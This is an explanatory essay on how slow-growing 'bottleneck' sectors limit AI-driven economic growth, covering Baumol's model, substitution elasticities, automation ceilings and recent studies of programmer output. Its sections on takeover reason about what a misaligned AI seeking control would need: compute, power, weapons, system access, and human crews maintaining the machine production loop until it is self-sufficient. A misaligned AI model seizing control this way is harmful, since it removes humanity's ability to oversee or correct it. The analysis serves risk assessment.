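# Bottleneck sectors as a limit on AI-driven growth and on AI takeover

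## What a bottleneck sector is

A bottleneck sector is a part of the economy whose slow growth limits total output, because the other parts cannot replace what it supplies. Economists have long used the idea to explain why schools and hospitals absorb a growing share of spending, and they now also use it to estimate how much artificial intelligence could speed up growth. The idea also bears on whether an AI system that turned against people could manage without human labor.

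Shoes are the simplest example. A town with 1,000 left shoes and 10 right shoes has only 10 pairs. A machine that makes another million left shoes adds no pairs, while one more right shoe adds one. Left shoes are therefore free, and a right shoe can sell for nearly the price of a pair.

Left and right shoes are complements: each is worth more when there is more of the other. Blue and black pens, for a writer who doesn't care about colour, are substitutes, since a box of one does the work of a box of the other. Most things lie somewhere between shoes and pens, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures where. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio in which they use two inputs when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Suppose that machine work halves in price relative to human work, and that σ stays constant:

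| σ | Machine work used per unit of human work | Spending on machine work relative to human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shoes) | no change | halves |
| 0.5 | rises 41% | falls 29% |
| 1 | doubles | no change |
| 2 | quadruples | doubles |

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, enough of the cheap input can make up for any shortage of the scarce one. When σ is below 1, the two are complements in the sense that the cheap input takes a shrinking share of spending and the scarce one limits output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that, in this case, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total production finite.

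A task that is essential and slow to improve is a weak link. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of development on this idea in 1993, drawing partly on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) retells the story. In growth models, the weak link stays slow while everything around it speeds up, rather than failing outright.

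The shoe example is too pessimistic in one respect, because left-shoe makers who lose their jobs to the machine can learn to make right shoes. In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy qualifies his own analogy for a bottleneck, an assembly line that moves at the pace of its slowest worker, in the same way. Some of the workers freed by automation can move to the slowest step, so the bottleneck can ease somewhat even if nobody there gets better at the job.

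### Baumol's argument

Four musicians take 25 to 30 minutes to play Haydn's Emperor Quartet, as they did in Haydn's day. The NZ Herald notes that the world economy has grown at least a hundredfold since then. How does that affect the price of a concert?

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, modelled an economy with two sectors. Output per hour of work grows at a steady rate *r* in the sector he called progressive, and does not grow in the other. His musical example of the second was a horn quintet, where a half-hour piece takes two and a half hours of labour and audiences would not welcome a reduction. The model depends mainly on the assumption that workers can move between the sectors, so wages in the two rise together in the long run.

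Suppose a factory worker and a nurse both earn $20 an hour. Output per hour in the factory grows 2% a year and pay grows with it, so after 35 years the factory worker makes twice as many air conditioners an hour and earns $40. The labour cost of each air conditioner is unchanged. The nurse still spends twenty minutes at each bedside, but the hospital must also pay $40 to avoid losing nurses to the factory. The labour cost of each visit therefore doubles, without any mismanagement by the hospital. The cost of the slow sector's product relative to the fast sector's rises at the rate *r* (2% a year in this example) for as long as the gap in productivity growth lasts, whatever happens to the general price level.

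The Baumol effect refers to both this rise in relative price and a rise in the slow sector's share of spending. The price rise is arithmetic, but the rise in spending share depends, as Baumol noted, on how buyers respond. If they buy half as much each time the price doubles, the share stays constant and the service shrinks toward nothing relative to everything else. He thought this had already happened to handmade furniture and to large stately houses, which take a lot of labour to run. Retailing and higher education took a growing share of spending because people kept buying them as they became more expensive.

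Baumol then asked what happens if an economy insists on having the two products in a fixed proportion, say one concert for every so many air conditioners. Workers must then move steadily into the slow sector, and the growth rate of total output is

*r* / (1 + *K*e^(*rt*)),

where *t* is time in years and *K* is the ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers at the start. Let half the workforce start in each sector, so that *K* is 1, and let *r* be 2%. Growth begins at 1% a year. After 35 years it is about 0.66%, and after a century about 0.24%, by which time some 88% of workers are in the slow sector. Total output can never more than double, however long the factories go on improving, because once everyone plays the horn there is nobody left to move.

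This is an extreme case, because few services improve as little as chamber music, and real buyers do shift toward what is cheap. Baumol called the difference between the sectors a matter of degree, and pointed out that a jet gets a lecturer from New York to California in fewer working hours. But the case shows that a sector is a bottleneck only if its productivity grows slowly and demand for its product persists as the price rises, which means σ between that product and the rest is below 1. The stately house also had slow productivity growth, but demand for it did not persist, so its decline did not hold back the rest of the economy.

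A sector's share of spending also differs from the quantity it produces. If the price of a bedside visit doubles and patients receive the same number of visits, the hospital's share of spending can rise with no more nursing. Using American industry data for 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus found in *Baumol's Diseases* that technologically stagnant sectors had rising relative prices and falling relative real output. So a sector's growing share of GDP does not show that a country is getting more of what the sector produces. Often it means that the sector's output has become more expensive compared with everything else.

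Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation, and suggest that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

### Tasks, sectors and why some work stays human

A sector, such as health care or construction, is a group of businesses and public bodies that supply similar goods or services. A task is a single piece of work within a sector, such as reading a scan, lifting a patient or explaining a diagnosis. Machines usually take over some of a sector's tasks rather than all of them at once, so the automated share (*f*) is the fraction of tasks that machines do instead of people.

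The distinction matters because it is easier to substitute a machine for a person within a task than to substitute one task for another. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which farmers did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. A machine can completely replace a person at tilling, but no amount of tilling replaces planting. Imas makes the same point about single jobs in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, using the example of a cook, who has to follow the whole recipe rather than most of it. A sector can therefore automate nearly all of its tasks and still be limited by how fast the remaining ones get done.

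One reason some tasks would stay with people is that machines cannot do them, or cannot yet do them at a tolerable price. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 tasks from American occupations on criteria such as how much unwritten know-how they need and how much data exists to learn from. He started from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people do easily, such as moving about and handling objects, are harder for machines than things people find difficult. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed to AI, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. This ranking is a forecast based on the nature of the tasks, and progress in robotics could overturn it.

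Laws can also keep a human in the process, however good the software is. For example, a rule that only a licensed physician may sign a prescription does this, and rules about who is responsible for a mistake may have the same effect.

Some buyers also want a person to do the work. Baumol had this in mind when he distinguished work that is only a means to a product from work that is itself the product. The buyer of an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how much labour went into it, but a concertgoer has paid to watch people play. James Riley and Simon Friis of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 people about 940 occupations. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, respondents accepted automation for about 30% of the occupations with AI as it was then, and for 58% when asked to imagine AI that was better and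 cheaper than a human. A summary from Harvard reports that better and cheaper AI made no difference for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. These are survey answers, and people may choose differently once they see the two prices side by side.

Engineering can remove a technical limit and a legislature can repeal a rule, but people may still want human company after both of those obstacles are gone.

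### Fast growth and loss of control

Some gains from technology are level effects, which are one-time rises in output. If a new technology makes an economy 10% richer over a decade, and the economy used to grow 2% a year, it will grow about 3% a year for ten years and then 2% again. Other changes raise the growth rate permanently, and over a long enough period they matter far more.

Explosive growth is growth in world output of about 30% a year or more. This threshold comes from Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years, according to Davidson's companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Clancy and his opponent, the researcher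 Tamay Besiroglu, use a similar threshold of ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade. If income per person grew that fast, it would rise as much in ten years as it ordinarily would in about 90.

Some growth equations go further and produce a finite-time singularity, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. This happens if feedback shortens each doubling time by the same proportion. If output takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, and so on, the doubling times add up to 40 years, so output doubles infinitely many times by year 40. Davidson argues that every model holds only within some range, and that physical limits would constrain output long before that date. A singularity is a sign that the model has left its range, but the fast growth before it may still be informative.

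Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world, and the word also refers to how fast this happens. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. People who worry about takeover mostly worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from what people intended. Takeover is different from human extinction. People could live on for centuries under AI systems they could not remove, and an engineered plague could kill everyone and leave no AI in charge. Bottlenecks are one reason a takeover might not lead to extinction, since an AI that still needs people to do physical work has a motive to keep them alive.

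### Two questions about slow work

The economic question is whether slow, human work limits the growth of the whole economy while AI speeds up the rest. Sceptics have a good deal of historical evidence on their side. Conversable Economist reports, from an essay by the economist Charles Jones, that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small slice of production, whereas AI that can do whatever a person can might take over many tasks at once. In 2023 he put the chance of explosive growth, once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, at 65%. Clancy put it at 10 to 20%.

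The other question is whether slow work would stop, or at least delay, an AI that seeks control. Work that limits growth would not necessarily limit such an AI. GDP counts everything people buy, including haircuts and funerals, so a sector that still relies on human labour holds back the total in proportion to what people spend there. A contest for control depends on particular capacities, such as computing power, electricity, weapons and access to other people's systems. Being unable to comfort the dying would not weaken an AI in such a contest. Licensing rules and customers' tastes would probably matter little too, since an AI seizing power would not need to please customers and would have little reason to obey licensing rules.

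Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain. In his example, a person uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to break into the financial system or a virology lab. This is misuse rather than takeover, but an AI acting on its own could exploit the same weakness.

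A sector can also be a bottleneck for AI takeover even though it may barely matter in a growth model. Machines need a production loop, the set of industries that make more machines: mining, materials, chips, power, construction, robots and transport. The crews who repair transformers or service the equipment in a chip factory account for a tiny share of GDP. But an AI that got rid of them before it was self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and copy itself with no humans left, would eventually lose its electricity supply.

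## How much output rises when part of the economy is automated

Suppose AI could do every task in the software industry instantly and for free, while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Total output would rise, but only up to a limit that depends on the share of the economy's income that went to those tasks beforehand and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else.

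Growth economists usually calculate the ceiling from a constant-elasticity production function, an equation that links total output to the quantities of different inputs at a fixed σ. Sort all tasks into two groups. Let *M* be the output of the tasks that machines are about to take over, *H* the output of all the others, and *Y* total output. Then

*Y*^*p* = *a* × *M*^*p* + *b* × *H*^*p*, where *p* = (σ − 1)/σ,

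and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. When σ is below 1, *p* is negative. At σ = 0.5 it is −1, and at σ = 0.3 it is about −2.33. The ceiling follows in three steps.

1. Divide both sides by *Y*^*p*. The two terms on the right now add up to 1, and in competitive markets they equal the shares of income that the two groups of tasks earn. Call the automated group's share *s*. The other term, *b* × (*H*/*Y*)^*p*, is then 1 − *s*.
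2. Let *M* grow without limit. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the automated group drops out of the equation. If *Y*′ is the new level of output, *Y*′^*p* = *b* × *H*^*p*.
3. Divide this by the old *Y*^*p*, which gives (*Y*′/*Y*)^*p* = 1 − *s*. Solving for the ratio gives

*Y*′/*Y* = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the arithmetic is the same as for the average speed of a car journey. Suppose a commuter spends a third of the travel time on the motorway and the rest in town traffic. Even if the motorway part took no time, the trip would still take two-thirds as long, so faster motorway driving can raise the average speed by at most 50%. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, for programs that can run only partly in parallel.

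Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software and to cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Cognitive work is harder to measure, so they assume it earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. The table shows how much total output would rise if each became infinitely productive.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
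|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti report 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives a multiplier of 1.19. If σ is 1 or above, making any task infinitely productive makes total output infinite.

At σ = 0.3, doubling cognitive output raises total output by 14%, and a tenfold increase achieves almost all of the 19% gain that infinite cognitive output would give. So it matters little whether AI makes this work ten times or ten thousand times more productive, and the share of tasks that AI reaches matters far more.

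### When freed workers move to other tasks

The ceiling holds only if nothing else changes, but people who used to write software or reports could do other work, and most would need to.

In the cognitive case, total output at σ = 0.3 rises by 48% instead of 19% if everyone who did cognitive work moves to manual work and this doubles the output of manual tasks. This assumes that cognitive and manual workers earn the same, and that the contribution of machines and buildings, which makes up the remaining third of the economy, doesn't change.

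The effect is larger in an economy with no input except labour. Let all tasks matter equally and let people start out evenly spread across them, so that the automated share, *f*, is also the share of income that the automated tasks used to earn. After machines take over those tasks, everyone crowds into the remaining 1 − *f*, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as many people. If machines do 95% of tasks, that is 20 times as many. The new multiplier is the old ceiling times this crowding factor:

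(1/(1 − *f*))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − *f*) = (1/(1 − *f*))^(1/(1 − σ)).

The next table gives total output as a multiple of its starting level, for infinitely productive machines.

| Automated share (*f*) | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
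| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

Baumol's economy, which produces concerts and air conditioners in fixed proportion, is the case of σ = 0. It began with half its workers in each sector and could at most double its output, which matches the new formula for *f* = 0.5. If workers could not change sectors, output could not rise at all. When 95% of tasks are automated, output can rise 20-fold even at σ = 0, entirely because workers change jobs.

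Jones and Tonetti's model also includes the larger exponent, in its description of labour concentrating on fewer tasks. But for infinite automation of 95% of tasks, they quote the result from the smaller exponent, which is that output rises by a factor of 3.6 at σ = 0.3. A reader who sees only that figure will think bottlenecks limit output much more than they do when workers can move to the remaining tasks.

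Something similar can happen inside a single job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. For example, five tasks each done to 90% of the best possible standard give an overall quality of 59%. If a machine takes over four of them at the same 90%, the worker can spend the whole day on the fifth and perhaps bring it to 99%. Overall quality then rises to 65%, even though the machine is no better than the worker was. Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, and the firm may do best to automate several at once even if machines improve gradually. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable.

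### A decade of explosive growth under a permanent ceiling

A 72-fold rise in output is a level effect, since it ends once machines have taken over the 95%. But if the rise takes ten years, output grows by an average of about 53% a year, well above the 30% that counts as explosive. The average stays above 30% for any transition shorter than about 16 years. Afterwards, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the last 5% of tasks, so the bottleneck limits long-run growth but doesn't rule out a decade of explosive growth.

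Real economies depart from this calculation's assumptions in ways that mostly lower the result. Programmers can't become nurses or electricians in a week, and some never would. The remaining tasks also need equipment and materials, so 20 times as many electricians would not do 20 times the wiring without more cable. The calculation also assumes that machines can do a practically unlimited amount of the automated tasks. If they did only ten times as much as people used to, output would rise about tenfold rather than 72-fold, because the automated tasks would then be the scarce ones. If they did a hundred times as much, output would rise about 62-fold.

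Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used the same formula in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* to argue that growth could be explosive even if people still did some essential tasks. In their example, people still do 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, so output rises 100-fold. They based σ on US estimates of substitution between capital and labour, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.87.

They acknowledged that the argument could fail. AI might never become abundant enough. They estimated that all the computing hardware then in existence could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Nobody had good information about how many tasks would stay with people. Output might also rise so slowly that growth never reached 30% in any year. They thought bottlenecks could plausibly prevent explosive growth if people kept a quarter of tasks and σ was about a third. The formula gives an eightfold rise in that case,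 or about 23% a year over a decade.

At σ = 0.3, output rises about 2.7-fold each time the human share of tasks halves, so going from 90% to 95% automation multiplies output by as much as automating the first 50% of tasks. If machines took over tasks at a steady pace over the decade, most of the growth would come at the end, and an economy that stalled at 80% automation would miss it.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered this argument less robust than two others, one about automated research and one about AI systems that can do any job. If such systems exist, no task would be a bottleneck, and investors could add workers by buying computers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the computing cost of one digital worker at about $15,000, assuming that software matched the efficiency of the human brain. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then grow by 30% a year, even without new technology.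 This result depends heavily on how much computation a brain does. If it does ten times as much as they assumed, explosive growth would have looked unlikely at the hardware prices of the time. They also considered nine objections, including regulation and the scarcity of land and energy, and found that none decisively ruled out explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

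### Estimates of σ

All of these results depend on σ, which is hard to observe. Statistical agencies record what firms pay for labour, machines and materials, but not what they pay for each task. Economists therefore mostly rely on estimates of how easily one broad input replaces another.

Much of the evidence compares capital (machines, buildings and software) with labour. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) studies how the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs moves together over time. Jones and Tonetti report Young's estimate for capital against labour as about 0.4 to 0.5. They also cite Oberfield and Raval, who estimated 0.5 to 0.7, and a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, who argue for an average of 0.3.

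None of these numbers is σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, a firm can do more of the tasks that machines already do and also give machines tasks that people used to do. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses, while σ between tasks covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti conclude that the estimates are an upper bound, and they set σ between tasks at 0.3.

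That value is partly a choice. Jones and Tonetti (2026) used 0.5 as the baseline in *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides for a January talk. The estimated gain from free cognitive work was therefore 50% in January and 18% in March, although the formula and the assumed share of GDP were the same. Jones and Tonetti also note in the slides that a 50% gain spread over a decade could add about 5 percentage points a year to growth (about 4 with compounding), but the gain would not recur.

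Jones and Tonetti have a separate reason for thinking σ is below 1. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, while computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. The fall is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is closer to 0.3 or 0.7.

*On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (Jerbashian, 2024), however, used data from nine European countries for 1996 to 2020 and found that information technology and intellectual property, such as software, were together substitutes for labour, with an elasticity above 1. Traditional capital was a complement. AI resembles software more than it resembles traditional capital. The finding therefore weakens the upper-bound argument, because with a bound above 1, σ between tasks could be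 either above or below 1. It does not show that σ is above 1, since software may replace people within tasks while the tasks themselves remain complements.

Estimates of σ between broad sectors depend on how economists define the sectors. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013) fitted models of household demand to American spending on agriculture, manufactured goods and services. They found that σ was about 0.85 when they classified each purchase by the final product, but close to zero when they divided it among the sectors that had produced its parts, so that a restaurant meal counted partly as farming and partly as manufacturing. If a third of the economy is automated, the ceiling formula gives a tenfold rise in output when σ is 0.85 and no rise when it is zero.

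Firms also seem to have little ability to substitute among the materials and parts they buy from one another. Enghin Atalay (2017) compared the prices American industries paid for these inputs with the quantities they bought, and found σ near zero. But he measured changes over short periods, and σ is generally lower in the short run than in the long run, because it takes time for workers to retrain, contracts to expire, and engineers to design new factories around current prices. If fuel doubles in price, a delivery company drives the same vans this year, but in ten years it can own electric ones.

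A long-run σ suits a change that takes fifty years. If AI took over most tasks in ten, firms and households would have much less time to adjust, so a lower σ would be the better guide for much of that decade. Workers would also lag in moving between jobs, for the same reason. The calculation therefore produces explosive growth when the transition is fast, which is also when its assumptions are hardest to meet.

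### Firms that redesign the work

A fixed σ also leaves out some of what firms do when one input becomes nearly free. A bank short of tellers can move its customers to an app, which removes the scarce task instead of speeding it up. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay, makes a similar argument in reply to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas come from a single stock that raises productivity across all tasks. The essay argues that inventors would have intense incentives to work on the bottleneck tasks in particular, because that work would be the most profitable. The model also assigns each task to either a person or a machine, but the essay points out that the two may perform a bottleneck task jointly, so that better machines make the people doing it more productive.

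These objections are reasonable, but the essay concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to model. The objections also don't show that σ is high. Inventions aimed at a bottleneck raise the output of the slow tasks, so they change *H* in the formula, whereas the ceiling assumes *H* is fixed. How much they can raise it depends on the task, since an inventor can do more about slow paperwork than about a patient who wants to talk to a person.

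*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models one kind of redesign, in which a firm gives AI a whole run of neighbouring steps, including some that a person would do better, to avoid handing the work back and forth. The firm needs every step of the process in fixed proportion, which is the strictest case, σ = 0. Its gain depends on how many steps AI can do and on whether those steps are adjacent. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. A firm can therefore get around some bottlenecks without σ changing, and a count of automatable tasks is a poor guide to how much it will gain.

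### What programmers' output shows

Software development is a useful test because programmers began using AI early and each stage of their work leaves a record. They save their changes in bundles called commits. They submit larger pieces of finished work as pull requests, which colleagues review before adding them to the product. Finally, they publish a release, a packaged version for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared their later output. The table gives output after adoption as a multiple of its earlier level. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the programmer types, while the newer agents write and edit whole files or pull requests.

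| Stage | Autocomplete alone | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the app stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

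Demirer and colleagues estimated σ from the autocomplete figures alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code and leaves every later stage to people. They fitted the values to how the gain shrinks from stage to stage, and found a σ of about 0.25 between the work passed on from one stage and the effort people put in at the next.

This is one of the few estimates for stages of the same work, so it is closer to σ between tasks than any estimate based on capital and labour. But it assumes a single σ for every stage, and that programmers put the same effort into the later stages as before, though they may well have shifted their time. Counting releases measures only quantity, so a programmer who used the saved time to improve each release would appear to have gained nothing. The app-store figures are weak evidence about σ in production, since new apps may go unused simply because people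 have no more time to spend on their phones.

With the study's fitted values, an infinite supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9%, roughly what autocomplete had already achieved. Yet developers who adopted agents that work alongside them increased their releases by about 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the larger gain to agents also helping with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The 9% ceiling applied only to a fixed set of automated tasks, and that set grew within three years.

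*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company where review became the bottleneck. The company's chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months of the study, pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44 by April 2026. Some of that increase would have happened without AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised pull requests by a factor of about 1.5. The gain was about 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

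The company's number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers elsewhere also report more review work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 78% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

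He and colleagues do not estimate σ, and they count pull requests but not releases or users, where the other study found the gains fading. The two studies roughly agree on pull requests. The company's records also provide evidence of substitution within a task. The total number of changes tripled, but by these figures the number with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold. The total could not have tripled if every change had needed a careful human review. The company let machines do much of the reviewing instead. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. But that measure misses faults that surface slowly, so it is too early to know whether the machines have replaced the reviewers or the company is getting less review.

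## What happens as automation spreads to more tasks

Output has a ceiling if the set of automated tasks is fixed, but that set has been growing for more than a century. If machines keep taking over more tasks, growth could speed up, hold steady or fade, and the machines' owners may or may not end up with all the income. The outcome depends mostly on how fast the last few tasks are automated, and on whether they are ever fully automated.

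Aghion, Jones and Jones worked through a simple version in 2019. In their model, machines do a fraction *f* of the tasks and people do the rest. Neither people nor machines get better at a given task. The only changes are that machines take over more tasks and people build more machines by investing a fixed share of output.

Two forces then pull on the machines' share of income. When a machine takes over a task, the payment for it goes to the machine's owner instead of a worker, so the share rises. But investment also makes machine work more plentiful relative to human work. Because σ is below 1, the price of machine work falls by more than its quantity rises, and the share falls. With *K* for the amount of machine work available and *L* for the amount of human work, the balance is

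machine income / wages = (*f*/(1 − *f*))^(1/σ) × (*L*/*K*)^((1 − σ)/σ).

At σ = 0.5, the ratio of machines' income to workers' income is (*f*/(1 − *f*))² × *L*/*K*. Suppose machines earn a third of income and *f* rises from 90% to 95%. Then *f*/(1 − *f*) rises from 9 to 19, and its square rises about 4.5-fold. If nothing else changed, the machines' share of income would rise from a third to 69%. If machine work per person also rises 4.5-fold, the two changes cancel, so machines still earn a third of income, and output per person quadruples.

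In the long run the forces do cancel, provided that machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year. People invest a fixed part of output, so the stock of machines ends up growing as fast as output does. Once machines do nearly everything, a constant ratio of machines to output means a constant share of income. If *x* is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, then

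growth of income per person = *x*/(1 − σ).

At σ = 0.5, an *x* of 1% gives 2% growth. At σ = 0.3, 2% growth requires an *x* of 1.4%, which halves the human share of tasks about every 50 years. The ceiling calculation gave a 2.7-fold gain per halving, which over 50 years is about 2% growth a year.

Workers can keep two-thirds of all income even as the share of tasks they do falls to one in a hundred, and later to one in a thousand. The prices of those tasks rise enough to make up for their shrinking number, an extreme case of the Baumol effect. The equations don't fix the machines' share at one-third, though. An economy that invests more has more machines for each dollar of output, and when σ is below 1, this lowers the machines' share of income.

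The result also depends on machines taking over fewer tasks each year. If they take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, that is 0.5% of all tasks when half are left, and 0.1% when a tenth are left. If they took over the same number of tasks every year, *x* would rise and growth would speed up until no tasks were left to automate.

Real machines do get better. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, added this and found that the same race can produce steady growth long before automation is nearly complete. Jones and Tonetti have estimates for American private business that look roughly like such a balance:

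| Year | Automated share (*f*) | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 42% |

The human share of tasks fell from 67% to 19%, losing about 1.7% of what remained each year, but the division of income barely changed for the first fifty years. The figures for *f* are rough. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool from OpenAI to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated, and they call this measurement "heroic".

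### How automation feeds on itself

Aghion, Jones and Jones took the pace of automation as given. Jones and Tonetti try to explain it in their forward model with a loop of four steps.

1. Research adds to a stock of ideas. Ideas get harder to find, so each time the stock doubles, research spending must rise eightfold to keep it growing at the same rate.
2. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. In the slower version of the model, 1% more ideas makes machines 4.1% more productive at their tasks and people 0.5% more productive at theirs.
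3. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply. As machines improve and wages rise, this happens to harder and harder tasks.
4. The extra output pays for more machines and more research, and the loop starts again.

Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. Weak links slow it down, because they limit how much output rises when machines improve. The remaining tasks also get steadily harder for machines. Near the end of the line, each halving of the human share requires the cost advantage of machines over people to grow about 15-fold, which in the slower version takes some 40 to 50 years at first. (The 15-fold figure assumes an exponent of 3.93. A table in the March 2026 draft prints 3.46 for that exponent and 3.93 for its neighbour, but only 3.93 reproduces the paper's other results.)

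The historical record shows how machines took over the first 81% of tasks but contains no information about the last few per cent, so Jones and Tonetti run the model under three different assumptions about how automation of those last tasks proceeds.

In one scenario, about 3% of tasks are never automated. Growth rises for decades and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. Machines do the other 97% of tasks, but their share of income falls towards zero because what they make becomes almost free.

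In another case, machines take over every task by some date. Their share of income goes to 100%, and people no longer limit output. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek discuss this case in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020). Output is proportional to the number of machines, so an economy can grow just by building more of them. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines yields 40 cents of output a year, people reinvest a fifth of it, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 8% − 5% = 3% a year. If machines also get 4% more productive each year, output grows 7% a year at first. After 17 years, the same dollar's worth of machines yields about 80 cents a year, and output grows about 15% a year. After 35 years, it grows about 31% a year.

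Growth in this example speeds up without limit, but output stays finite at every date. Output would become infinite by a definite date (a finite-time singularity) only if some of it were spent on research that made machines improve faster, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

Their baseline lies between these outcomes, with the share of tasks left to humans shrinking towards zero without reaching it. The machines' share of income settles at about 36%, much as in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Growth may level off or explode, depending on the strength of the feedback loop.

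### Two speeds

Jones and Tonetti ran all three endings at two speeds. In the slow case, machines go on improving as they have across private business since 1950. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, gives these results:

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
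| Growth at the start of the simulation | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with trend | 13% higher in 2060 | about 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless humans keep doing some essential tasks. Growth doesn't pass 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, until the 2050s. In the slow case, nothing dramatic happens in the lifetimes of most people alive today. According to a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, income would become infinite in about two centuries even if machines eventually do everything.

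The simulation of the fast case starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, but American growth did not shift to such a path that year. The fast case is better read as a growth explosion that takes roughly 40 years from whenever machines across the economy begin to improve like computers.

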